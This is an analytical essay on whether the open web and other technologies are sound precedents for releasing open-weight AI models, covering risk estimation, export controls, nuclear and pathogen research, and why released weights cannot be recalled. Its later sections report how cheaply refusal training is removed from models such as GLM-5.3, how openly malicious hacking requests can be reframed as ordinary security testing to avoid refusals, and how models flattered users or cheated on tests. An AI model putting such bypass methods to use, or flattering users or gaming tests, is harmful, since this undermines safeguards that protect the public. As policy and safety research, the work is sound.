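The top row is roughly the record of downloadable language models, counting from OpenAI's full release of GPT-2 in November 2019. By itself, that record provides almost no evidence about rare disasters. The web's own record is also too short. If the true risk were 1% a year, there would be a 70% chance of 35 years without a catastrophe, but also a 63% chance of at least one in a century.

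The 8% is an upper bound and shouldn't be treated as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds to be on the safe side may lead to worse decisions. They recommend using everything else one knows about the risk. Assuming ignorance still requires a choice, because ignorance can be represented in more than one way. Treating every yearly rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at the start gives an expected rate of 2.7% after 35 quiet years, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives 1.4%.

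Attacks on computers mostly destroy data and steal money. Organisations keep backups, and people can fall back on paper and telephones for a while. The true rate of catastrophe from the web is therefore probably far below 8%. This estimate rests on understanding what an attack on a computer can do, and hardly at all on the length of the web's record. The same reasoning applies to AI only if the worst things people can do with AI are of the same kind, which is premise 4.

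The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which can make it badly misleading. In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% in the first year and grows by a fifth every year after that. There is then about a 74% chance that the first 35 years pass without one. Yet the risk in year 36 is almost 6%, and the chance of a catastrophe in years 36 to 45 is about 80%. Most of the first 35 years carried little risk, so getting through them safely is poor evidence about the years to come.

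Nobody knows whether AI risk behaves like this. Defences improve too, and the risk could fall, as the risk from fast worms did after Microsoft started sending out automatic updates. But anyone who extrapolates from a quiet period needs a reason to think that conditions will stay similar, and AI models are becoming more capable.

### Bostrom's urn

A good record can't rule out the kind of disaster that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, and he doesn't credit this to wise policy: "We have just been lucky." People also can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things.

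His main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and today only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the thought experiment, anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

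Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he couldn't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government banned nuclear physics, bored students would work out the reason, and scientists abroad would discover it themselves. After a few cities had been destroyed, a government might confiscate glass and batteries and search people's homes. Some people would still have the materials, and a few would use them. Szilard could not have learned from the history of earlier inventions whether he lived in that world or ours.

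Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains a black ball. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, no one can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. By comparison, NotPetya cost about 0.01% of one year's world GDP.

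This is a problem for premise 3, because repairing a failure requires surviving it. Repair worked after the Morris worm, but it would not work if nuclear weapons were easy to make. Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doesn't claim that open-weight AI is a black ball. But a sufficiently capable model could make some destructive technology much easier to use, and the difficulty of building nuclear weapons has protected us from them.

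Taken alone, though, Bostrom's urn could be used to argue against any new technology. Nobody could have proved that the printing press, or the web in 1991, would not cause an unforeseen catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson, in his reply to Bostrom, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or hacking. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law".

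The remedy might also be terrible. Bostrom thinks that a general ability to cope with black balls like easy nukes would require real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects such surveillance even assuming that a black ball exists.

These objections are right about vague fears, such as the worry that something terrible might happen, which applies to every invention. They have much less force against someone who can describe how a particular release could lead to a particular disaster and test how hard each step is. For example, researchers can check whether a model lets a biology student do what used to take an expert.

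Another reason to be wary of good records is that only survivors can look back on them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record understates how often disasters such as asteroid impacts would wipe out all observers, since nobody would be left to count them. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes how much this matters. It matters little for the web's record, because hardly anyone thinks a computer worm could have killed everyone, and people would have noticed any smaller catastrophe.

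People choose their precedents after they know how things turned out, and this more ordinary kind of selection matters more. The web and open-source software come to mind because they succeeded. Asbestos and leaded petrol were also useful products that companies sold before governments dealt with them, and their harm went on for decades after doctors had recognised it.

### GPT-2 and other alarms

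Predictions of disaster have a poor record too, and defenders of open AI often cite GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model, which had 1.5 billion weights and could write coherent paragraphs, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but declined to release it. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing emails. It published a much smaller version instead, followed by larger ones in May and August.

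OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, so the last increase in size added little. A team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that it could train GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda, but not that any extremists were doing so. Oren Etzioni, who ran a rival laboratory, told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

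He had a point. GPT-2 was a weak model that sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and the feared misuse didn't show up in the nine months OpenAI watched for it. Some scepticism about the next warning is fair, especially as Amodei was one of the people who signed the announcement.

But OpenAI had not predicted a disaster. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure it was right. In *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, it wrote that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". Jack Clark, its policy director, defended the exercise as practice for harder cases. GPT-2's harmlessness is good evidence that similar models are harmless, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of models that can find security holes in other people's software.

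It also matters how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered, and for how long. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of all threats. A lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence that none occurred for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because no developer can monitor the copies people run privately.

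Other alarms about information have also proved exaggerated. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a law whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which covered people who knowingly helped a crime. Instructions remained easy to find, and some bombers have used them, including the brothers who attacked the Boston Marathon in 2013, but societies have coped without a general ban. Such cases are a reason to demand good evidence from people who predict catastrophe, though they don't show that every such prediction will be wrong.

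### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give premise 4 its most careful defence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. A new capability has no effect on the economy until companies build products around it and people change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they had to redesign their factories to benefit. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of all working hours. If AI spreads as slowly as this, there should be time to notice problems and fix them.

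Slow adoption protects less against people who mean harm. A hospital may need years to approve a new tool, but a thief can use it the day he downloads it. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can skip "the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what they call resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

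The web is Kapoor and Narayanan's leading example of resilience. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the response was to pay people for reporting security holes, test software automatically, and improve operating systems and the distribution of fixes, rather than restrict access to computers. They admit that the transition was painful, and that for a while teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

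They contrast this with nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can get powerful AI, such as a ban on open weights. Many organisations know how to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper, so they expect powerful AI to spread despite such policies. If open models are only months behind, a ban would delay access by only a few months, and a society that had relied on it would be unprepared when it failed. They also fear that governments would need ever more power to enforce the restrictions, starting with licences for models and perhaps ending with limits on where AI researchers can travel. They ask supporters of restrictions to say how far they would go. That is a fair demand, and Amodei's proposal partly meets it, since he rejects a ban and would exempt less capable models from testing.

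But their position gives only limited support to the argument from the web. Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of AI catastrophe because there is "no useful reference class", meaning no set of similar past cases from which to work out the odds. The same objection applies to anyone who infers from the web that AI will be safe. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, similarly argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI belongs with earlier technologies.

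Their advice is also more cautious than the conclusion that open AI will stay bearable. They favour open releases because competition and wide access for defenders make society more resilient, but they concede that the same releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared. So they recommend going ahead carefully and being ready to change course. And they don't think that resilience comes for free. They call the American government's efforts so far underwhelming, and they list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that still lack good defences. (Kapoor is a senior fellow at Mozilla, which signed the July letter, but these are not the admissions of someone who is simply arguing its case.)

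### The premises still in dispute

Few people would deny that the web had no central gatekeeper, or that most societies have been able to bear the harm it has caused so far. The serious disputes are about premises 3 and 4.

The web's record is partly the result of openness and repair, but gatekeepers, criminals' restraint and luck also contributed. Nobody has worked out how much each mattered. If the main cause was volunteers finding faults and sharing fixes, open AI can hope for the same help. But companies that could block a sender or update a machine remotely may have contributed most, in which case a developer who publishes weights is giving up much of what made the web bearable.

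Premise 4 is even harder to settle because it depends on facts about AI that studying the web more closely can't establish: whether people can repair a model after its release, how much skill it gives people beyond what a search engine already offers, whether defenders gain as much from it as attackers do, and how it behaves when nobody is monitoring it.

If the answers go against premise 4, the argument from the web fails, but open AI could still turn out fine, because open models might add very little to what criminals and terrorists can already do. Siegel's question about added risk is a better place to start, since it doesn't depend on any resemblance between AI and the web.

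## Comparisons with encryption, nuclear technology and pathogen research

People who reject the web as a precedent for AI usually have another one in mind. Supporters of open weights often cite encryption, which the American government tried and ultimately failed to restrict. People who want controls tend to cite nuclear weapons. Biologists have argued for two decades over whether to publish research on dangerous viruses. The choice of comparison often settles the conclusion in advance, so it helps to ask the same questions about each: how much harm one user can do, whether that user needs a scarce material or skill, whether defenders can keep up, whether anyone can undo a mistake, and whether controls worked where governments tried them.

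### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, it was used almost entirely by soldiers, diplomats and spies. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how two people who had never met could exchange secret messages without agreeing on a key beforehand, which made encryption useful to businesses and ordinary people.

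American law classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a government licence to sell them abroad. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain how this weakened security at home too. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want the expense of building two versions of each product, so Americans often got the export version, with its weaker encryption.

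Under a deal struck in 1992, companies could easily export certain encryption products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and an eavesdropper who has no better method must try them one at a time. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which a personal computer of the time could try in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or about 65,000, times as long to break as a 40-bit key, and a 128-bit key takes 2^88 times as long, which is far beyond any computer. Using a longer key adds almost no work for its owner. This gives defenders of encrypted messages an enormous built-in advantage, and nobody has found anything similar for AI.

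The controls also had to contain something one person could make. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program, PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), with keys far longer than the rules allowed. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that people uploaded it only to American sites, but foreigners got hold of it, and the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years. The case ended without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government didn't object. Another engineer, Phil Karn, learned that he could send a book of encryption code abroad but not a floppy disk containing the same code.

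Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. The department said he did, even for the academic paper describing it, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that source code counts as speech because programmers write it for other people to read. It held that the government could not require a licence for such speech under a scheme that gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no court review.

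The case would be a weak precedent for open weights. The court withdrew the opinion pending a rehearing that never took place. The judges also expressed no view on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and a model's weights resemble object code more than anything people write for each other to read. They also noted that the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, a claim it might well make about a sufficiently dangerous model.

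By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products, in nearly 70 countries, and found their quality comparable to that of American products. Congress was moving towards loosening the rules itself. In September the Clinton administration announced that it would relax them, and new regulations in January 2000 freed most products sold to the general public. Diffie and Landau also credit open-source software for the change. The old policy assumed that an identifiable company made each product, and it had little control over programmers scattered around the world.

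### What happened after the controls ended

In *Excerpts from Congressional Testimony of FBI Director Louis Freeh* (1995), Freeh warned that if law enforcement lost its power to intercept communications, it would be "unable to recover". He wanted manufacturers to deposit spare keys that the police could obtain with a court's permission. The government had already tried a version of this in 1993 with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls, but the public disliked it and a computer scientist, Matt Blaze, found a flaw in it. In his 1997 *Encryption Statement*, Freeh told senators that strong encryption without spare keys "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". Yet he reported that encryption had frustrated the FBI's court-approved surveillance only 12 times in 1996, up from 5 the year before.

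For a long time the forecast looked wrong. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) reported that in 2015, 15 years after the rules changed, police encountered encryption in only seven state wiretaps and in six of the 1,403 wiretaps authorised by federal judges. Then messaging apps such as WhatsApp began encrypting everything by default. The U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) lists 525 wiretaps that encountered encryption, equal to about 30% of the 1,735 authorised that year. Investigators failed to decipher 486 of them.

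Encryption did come to defeat many wiretaps, as Freeh predicted, but this took about two decades and doesn't seem to have devastated policing as he feared. Wiretap investigations led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, slightly more than the year before, and America's violent crime rate is far lower than in 1997. Police can also get evidence from phone location records and seized devices. Diffie and Landau found no sign that encryption contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and thought that tracking who contacts whom was more useful against terrorists than listening to their calls.

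These figures understate the harm somewhat. They omit intelligence wiretaps, and they can't include cases where the police never applied for a wiretap because they expected to hear nothing useful. Encryption also hides images of child abuse from platforms that would otherwise report them.

The export controls also did harm. Web software kept supporting the weak "export" keys long after anyone needed them, and in 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick many servers into using one. This attack, Logjam, exposed about 8.4% of the most popular websites, according to The Daily Dot. Alex Halderman, one of the researchers, blamed it directly on the policies of the 1990s. *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) traced a related flaw, FREAK, to the same rules.

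Encryption is the best precedent for openness, but an imperfect one, because it conceals what people do without making them better at it. PGP can hide a bank robber's messages, but it can't teach him to rob a bank or do part of the job for him, as people worry an AI model could.

Diffie and Landau think the controls on encryption succeeded for forty of their fifty years, while a few companies built encryption machines mainly for governments. The controls failed once a lone programmer could write the software. Lone programmers can't yet train a leading AI model, but once its weights are published, they can copy it as easily as they copied PGP. The history of encryption is therefore good evidence that governments would struggle to contain published weights, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't influence the companies that train models.

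### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to run an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government asked a court to stop it. Morland and his editor said that all the information came from public sources, and that readers needed the article to see that official secrecy was a sham.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government. He thought the article might save a medium-sized country from pursuing blind alleys. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industrial base and a team of talented scientists. In the late 1930s French physicists had overlooked that neutrons released by splitting one atom could split others, and it took about a year for anyone to notice.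 Warren thought that delaying other countries could matter a great deal, even if they would get the bomb eventually.

Warren's main argument was the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which a later court could put right, while wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war. Like Bostrom's urn, this argument would justify too many restrictions without an estimate of how likely the disaster is, and Warren didn't give one.

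The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that other newspapers then printed the information, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November. Whatever Morland's article revealed, it did not lead to a rush of new hydrogen bombs. Five countries had them at the time, and only India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested one. Many outside experts doubt India's claim.

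In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked newly qualified physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in less than three years, but they had no plutonium or enriched uranium to build it with. The plants that make these materials are large and difficult to hide, and international inspectors track most of the material in civilian use.

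President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Much of the reason is control of nuclear material, along with treaties and American promises to defend allies who might otherwise have built their own bombs. Secrecy also helped, mainly by protecting methods of making the material. Centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s sped up Pakistan's programme, and he later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

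### AI's closest equivalent to plutonium

Advanced chips are the best candidate for something governments could track to find out who is training powerful models. Only a few companies can make these chips, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, running for months in data centres that are too big to hide easily. Asawa and Gonzalez (2026), in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, add that the necessary data, talent and equipment are increasingly out of reach for anyone outside the big laboratories.

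The comparison with nuclear weapons weakens once a developer publishes the weights. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a few servers are enough even for the largest open-weight models. Each bomb also needs its own supply of plutonium, while a million people can copy the same weights. In this respect, publishing weights is more like handing out enriched uranium than printing Morland's article, because the most expensive step has already been done.

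The comparison with nuclear technology also makes AI sound too dangerous. Bomb-grade uranium has very few peaceful uses, while most people use AI models for tasks such as writing code and drafting letters. Chips still matter after a model is released, because someone with one server can't run as many agents as someone with a data centre. Controlling chips can therefore limit the scale of misuse even when it can't prevent access.

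Asawa and Gonzalez accept that publishing every detail of nuclear weapons would have been a mistake, but they argue that "AI is not a nuclear weapon" because it has many more uses and much more of the civilian economy depends on it. They also point out a drawback of secrecy that the nuclear comparison can obscure. Independent scientists understood enough physics to challenge their governments over nuclear policy, but fewer and fewer people outside the AI companies know how the strongest models work. They want publicly minded research institutions to get secure access to these models, with rules that stop the companies from choosing friendly researchers or cutting off critical ones.

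### Flu papers and a mail-order virus

In 2005 American government scientists and their colleagues published the remaining parts of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed perhaps 50 million people, and recreated the virus in a laboratory. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that people could misuse, quickly supported publication. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) notes that there was little public debate.

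By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people confirmed to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, caused an uproar by reporting that they had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people in flu research. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier describing his version as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

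That December the board voted unanimously to recommend that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Its main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the likely benefits for vaccines and for monitoring wild birds did not justify the risk of misuse. The board could only advise, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains. Forty flu researchers also paused such work for a year, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*.

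Supporters of publication argued that health workers who monitor birds had to know which mutations were dangerous before they could look for them. Other scientists couldn't check the results without the methods, and vaccine researchers might need them too. Opponents replied that a few readers might want to start a pandemic, and that even honest laboratories might have an accident while repeating the experiments. In 1977 a flu strain that had been missing for about twenty years reappeared, probably from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and its descendants circulated until 2009.

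As a compromise, the board wanted the full details to go only to people with a legitimate need for them. But somebody had to decide who those people were and send them the details. Ken Berns, a board member, told *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international system for this and that no agency would take it on. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization led to a letter in which 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board then looked at revised papers, decided the viruses were less dangerous than they had seemed, and reversed its advice. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* followed in June. Asawa and Gonzalez's plan for limited access to AI models could fail in the same way unless someone sets up an institution to manage access before a dispute begins.

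The horsepox case showed that information was only part of the problem. David Evans and Ryan Noyce, at the University of Alberta, made the horsepox virus for about $100,000 from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier, and published their method in 2018. Horsepox doesn't threaten people, and the company that funded the work hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that a similar method might recreate smallpox, which vaccination had wiped out by 1980 and which officially survives in only two laboratories. Evans replied that other scientists had already made the polio virus from scratch in 2002, so nobody should have been surprised. Both sides had a point, since a method can be possible in principle for years before someone shows how cheap it has become.

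No attack is known to have used any of these papers, but by the method in the previous section, the 21 years since the 1918 paper rule out only a yearly rate above about 13%. It is more reassuring that working with viruses takes practical skill, which people mostly learn in a laboratory, not from a paper. Many DNA suppliers also check orders for dangerous sequences, and those checks remain in place after a paper is public. Researchers have begun to test whether AI models can teach much of that practical skill. If models can, the record of published papers will be a poor guide to the risk from published weights.

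### The comparisons side by side

Open-weight AI spreads like encryption but is much harder to create. Its everyday misuse resembles misuse of the web, while the misuse that worries people most would resemble misuse of a pathogen. Relying on a single precedent therefore means taking a side on the entries marked "disputed" in the last row.

| Technology | Harm one user can do | Scarce material or skill | Can defence keep up? | Can people undo a mistake? | Did control work? |
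|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Large losses, but bearable so far | Little | Mostly, with help from many gates | Often, through fixes and takedowns | Partly, without a central gatekeeper |
| Encryption | Hides crimes but doesn't teach them | Little since the 1990s | Yes, because longer keys are cheap | They can't recall software, but can replace faulty versions | For about forty years, at a cost to security |
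| Nuclear weapons | Could destroy a city | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Hardly, though states can deter each other | No | Largely, through material more than secrecy |
| Pathogen research | Possibly a pandemic | Laboratory skill | Slowly, since vaccines take time | No | Rarely for papers; better for materials |
| Open-weight AI | Fraud and hacking; mass-casualty attacks are disputed | Many chips for training, few for running | Disputed | They can't recall the weights; whether they can repair the harm is disputed | Disputed; open models trail by months |

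## Why released weights cannot be recalled or repaired

A developer can withdraw a closed model, but not one that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned its users to the previous version. That August it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people now download from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have reversed this release. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same faults, OpenAI could have published a better version, but people who had the old one could have kept using it.

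### Who can remove, fix and refuse

Suppose a web page, an installed program, a closed model and a downloaded model each turn out to be harmful.

| | Web page | Installed program | Closed model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove it? | The site's owner or its hosting company | The owner of each computer; the maker can only stop offering new copies, unless it built in a remote switch | The developer, for everyone at once | Whoever holds each copy |
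| Who can fix it? | The site's owner | The maker, if the computer's owner accepts updates | The developer, for everyone at once | Anyone can publish a better version, but each holder decides whether to use it |
| Who can see its users? | The site and its host, at least as network addresses | The maker, if the program reports back | The developer, including what they ask | Nobody, if they run it privately |
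| Who can bar one user? | The site, by blocking an account or address | The maker, if the program needs an account | The developer, until the user opens another account | Nobody, if the user runs it privately |

Taking down an open-weight model would still stop many casual users. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop hosting it. The largest models also need more computing power than most people own. Ahmed (2026) makes this point about the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. But a takedown would not stop a criminal group that had saved a copy and could rent a few servers under a false name.

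Permanence is also one of the main reasons to want an open-weight model. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) often argues for running models at home, because nobody can then take the model away, raise its price or quietly change it. Honest users may even find an open model easier to repair, because volunteers can retrain it and share the result if its developer goes bankrupt or loses interest. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model.

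### Leaked files and old software

The open web has also carried dangerous code that nobody could recall, such as Mirai's source code and the hacking tools behind WannaCry. WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed an available fix. If people have coped with this, it isn't obvious why released weights should be worse.

Released weights are hard to repair partly because the person with the faulty copy may not want it fixed. In 1988 an administrator with a security hole in his email software was a potential victim, so he was glad to install the repair once it reached him. When old software goes unrepaired, it's usually because its owners are careless or their devices can't accept updates. But if a model's fault is that it helps people commit fraud, a fraudster will have chosen it for that reason. He has no use for a safer version and can keep the old one indefinitely.

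The Mirai malware is a closer comparison, because criminals held the copies and wanted them to work. The remedy was to repair the targets, as Deutsche Telekom did when it updated its customers' routers. Repairing targets can also work against misuse of AI, and this is the best argument against the view that irreversible release is disastrous in itself.

Repairing the targets of an attack works less well against a general skill than against a particular tool. The tool behind WannaCry lost most of its value once people had patched the vulnerability it exploited. A model that can find new vulnerabilities keeps much of its value after each patch, although it becomes less useful as defenders get better models of their own. Some targets, such as the human immune system, are also much harder to repair quickly than a router.

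### Why trained refusals don't last

The safeguards inside a model are easy to remove because of how developers add them. A developer first trains the model on an enormous collection of text, from which it learns most of what it knows. Much shorter training then teaches it to answer helpfully and to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer those requests usually remains in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues that calls what this later training adds a "wrapper" around the model's underlying abilities. Someone who wants to undo this training only has to get the model to stop refusing, without teaching it anything difficult.

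Closed models have the same weakness, and people sometimes prompt them into answering. But their developers can add separate filters that check each request and each answer. A developer can publish such filters alongside open weights, but the user can leave them off.

A company that retrains a model for its own customers may accidentally weaken the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at best hope to make removing them so laborious that few people bother.

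Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss alone. Many users of these models probably want nothing worse than violent fiction or fewer lectures. But altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, so removing safeguards already does serious harm.

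### The safeguards of GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 after delaying it two weeks for more safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The safeguards matter more than usual because GLM-5.3 performed nearly as well in hacking tests as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected users.

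*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. Simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic's researchers also altered the weights to remove the refusals. According to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*, they had never used the technique before, yet they cut the refusal rate from more than 90% to 3% with about $4,400 of computing. Ahmed instead reports a rate of 6%, and Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks.

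Any of these sums is small for a criminal group, and only one person has to pay it, because everyone else can download the result. DonanımHaber reports that people were sharing copies without safeguards by the end of September, within two months of the release.

Anthropic chose the tests and has an interest in this result, because it competes with open models and, as Ahmed notes, is considering a stock market listing. Comparing a downloaded model with a Claude that Anthropic protects on its own servers is a fair test of what a criminal could get from each, but a poorer test of which company trained its model more carefully.

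Outside tests support the general finding, though not the exact figures. Irregular, a security company that has also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, asked the official version of GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

The US government's CAISI had found something similar in July with the previous model, GLM-5.2. That model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. Security researchers do this work legitimately, so their requests are hard to distinguish from an attacker's. An attacker who describes the job as ordinary security testing may not need to remove any safeguards.

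Neither Irregular nor CAISI tested a copy with its refusals removed, so the estimate of what removal costs still depends on Anthropic's work. There is much stronger evidence that removal is possible. OpenAI reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero when it tried, even though it had good reason to want its own open model to look safe.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Some researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards survive tampering. Circuit breaking, for example, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material while leaving the rest alone. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal processing to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

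Neither has lasted long against people who hold the weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that researchers have consistently undone existing methods within several hundred training steps, and often far fewer. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has seen a batch of examples. They left another method, TAR, out of their tests because it was expensive and delicate, and earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and still failed to resist retraining. Petropoulos and colleagues think it is too early to give up on such methods. But no developer can yet rely on one to make a dangerous model safe to publish.

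### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* describes a more promising idea, which is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, one on the full collection of text and the others on filtered versions of it.

The filter first searched each document for terms associated with biological weapons research and kept the roughly 91% that contained few or none. The strictest version discarded the rest. A less strict version, used in the last phase of training, passed them to a small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, which kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing that went into training.

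O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about harmless biology closely related to the dangerous kind, to avoid testing the models on real weapons. The filtered models did badly on these questions but showed no decline in unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text, over up to 10,000 steps. The models still resisted, for more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. This makes sense, because retraining has to teach a filtered model the subject, whereas it only has to change the behaviour of a model that refuses.

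The result is encouraging but limited. The models were small, and even the unfiltered one got only about half the questions right, when guessing would get a quarter. Three hundred million tokens is also less than a thousandth of the 550 billion each model originally trained on. Someone with the right texts could keep training the model, although a novice would struggle to know which texts to collect.

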